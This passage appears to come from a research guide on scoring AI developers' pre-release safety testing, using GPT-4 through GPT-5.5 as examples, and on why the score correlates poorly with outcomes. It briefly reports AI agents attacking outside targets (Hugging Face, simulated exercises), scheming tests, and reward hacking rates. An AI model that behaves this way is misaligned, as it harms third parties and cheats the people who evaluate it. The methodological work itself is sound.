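score = 100 × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅)

Equal weights of 0.2 are the obvious choice when people disagree about which measure matters most. Someone who distrusts developers' accounts of their own work could instead double the weight of the last three measures, because they depend on outsiders. The card and the domains would then get 0.125 each, and the other three measures 0.25 each.

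Because of the unknowns, each release again gets a range instead of a single score. At the bottom of its range, GPT-5.5 gets 1 for its card, 0.8 for domains, 0.8 for evaluators, 0.67 for government testing and 0.5 for time, since two weeks is 10 weekdays, half of 20. With equal weights, its score is 75.

| Release | Equal weights | Double weight on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32 to 64 | 23 to 55 |
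| o1 | 52 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| GPT-5 | 65 to 82 | 63 to 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 to 88 | 72 to 85 |

Changing the weights doesn't change the order. If every release gets the lowest score in its range, both weightings rank the releases by date, with GPT-5.5 highest. If every release gets the highest score in its range, both put o1 first. The missing facts affect the ranking far more than the weights do, and because of them o1 could rank anywhere from first to last. The only firm result is that GPT-4 scores below GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With equal weights, the top of GPT-4's range is less than a point below the bottom of GPT-5's.

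The scales deserve at least as much scrutiny as the weights. The government testing scale gives credit for publication, so GPT-5 gets only a third of the marks even though two institutes tested it. If any government test earned full marks, then with double weight on outsiders the bottom of GPT-5's range would rise from 63 to 80, level with GPT-5.5. Either scale is defensible, depending on whether the researcher wants to measure practice or disclosure.

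Adding up the measures also lets a developer easily make up for a serious weakness. With equal weights, cutting the longest access from 20 weekdays to ten lowers the score by ten points, while naming three more evaluators raises it by 12. A company could therefore improve its score by giving more organisations less time. The measures also overlap. Outside organisations' scheming tests on GPT-5 count both as a tested domain and towards the number of evaluators.

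The profile should therefore be the main result. Researchers who need a single number, for example to sort a long list of releases, should publish it as a range, along with the weights, the scales and the profile.

### Why the series explains little else

People who build such a series will want to compare it with other data, such as how often models misbehave or how many incidents follow a release. These comparisons are mostly unconvincing, for four reasons.

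Evaluation and model capability both increased over the same years. GPT-5.5 had more reported testing than GPT-4, but it was also far more capable and had different uses and safeguards. The series will also correlate with anything else that grew between 2023 and 2026, such as the number of users or spending on data centres.

Developers also test more when they expect more risk. OpenAI wrote its test with an unauthorised target nearby after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk update and spent less time on it than on GPT-5. If riskier models go on to cause more incidents, a chart will show heavily tested models causing more incidents, even if the testing prevented some. Medical researchers face the same problem because the sickest patients get the most treatment, and a careless analysis can make the treatment look harmful.

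More testing also finds more problems. Suppose each week of testing has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw. The expected number found among *F* flaws in *k* weeks is:

*F* × (1 − 0.8ᵏ)

A model with ten flaws will have about two on record after one week of testing. A safer model with six flaws will have between three and four on record after four weeks, so it will look worse. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra would have had a cleaner record if UK AISI had not run the simulated exercises in which the model attacked outside targets.

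Finally, there are fewer independent cases than there are releases. Models from one company often share a base model, a safety team and a set of tests. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of releases, *m* the number per developer, and *r* how similar one developer's releases are, from 0 (no more alike than releases from different developers) to 1 (identical). Forty releases from five developers, with *r* at 0.6, provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The four releases above all come from OpenAI, so they can't show what any other developer would have done.

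### Comparisons that hold up better

Comparing developers within the same year removes the effect of anything that affected all of them at once, such as a new law. In the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35 on the same indicators. The index's researchers prepared Anthropic's report, but this would usually lower a score, so it probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. But the two companies tied on the indicators for risks and for safeguards built into the model, so the lead is not evidence that Anthropic tested more.

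Companies still differ in size, money and models. Same-year grades are also hard to interpret, because the reviewers for the AI Safety Index grade both a company's risk assessment and the harms its models cause. If the two grades match, better testing may have reduced the harms, or reviewers who think well of a company may have given it higher grades on both.

A researcher can avoid that by taking the outcome from an evaluator who did not code the practice and who ran the same tests on every developer's models. The security company Gray Swan now publishes such results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Rates of reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.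 Because Gray Swan runs the same tests on every model, a developer that does more of its own testing does not get a worse record as a result.

The tracker has limits as a source of outcomes. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests, and it was one of OpenAI's evaluators for GPT-5. The results also depend heavily on which model and benchmark are chosen. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the worst results on reward hacking, while its Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection.

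Tracking one evaluator's work with one developer, such as METR's with OpenAI, is also safer than pooling several such pairs, though a change in the time or access the evaluator gets may still reflect the model being tested.

The most convincing evidence would come from a change in testing unrelated to the model. The White House's request that developers hold back new models from UK AISI comes close, because which models the institute could test may have depended on politics rather than on a developer's view of the risk. But the request covered the newest frontier models, which are also the riskiest, and it affected too few releases for a real comparison.

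Researchers should set the coding rules before they look at any outcomes, whichever comparison they choose. The example above allows two weightings, two scales for government testing, a cap on evaluators or none, and four ways to measure time, which makes 32 versions of the score. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false finding, the chance of at least one would be 81%. The versions overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. If the researchers save a dated copy of the rules with its hash before anyone collects the outcomes, readers can check which version they had planned to use. The researchers can then publish the other 31 versions alongside it.
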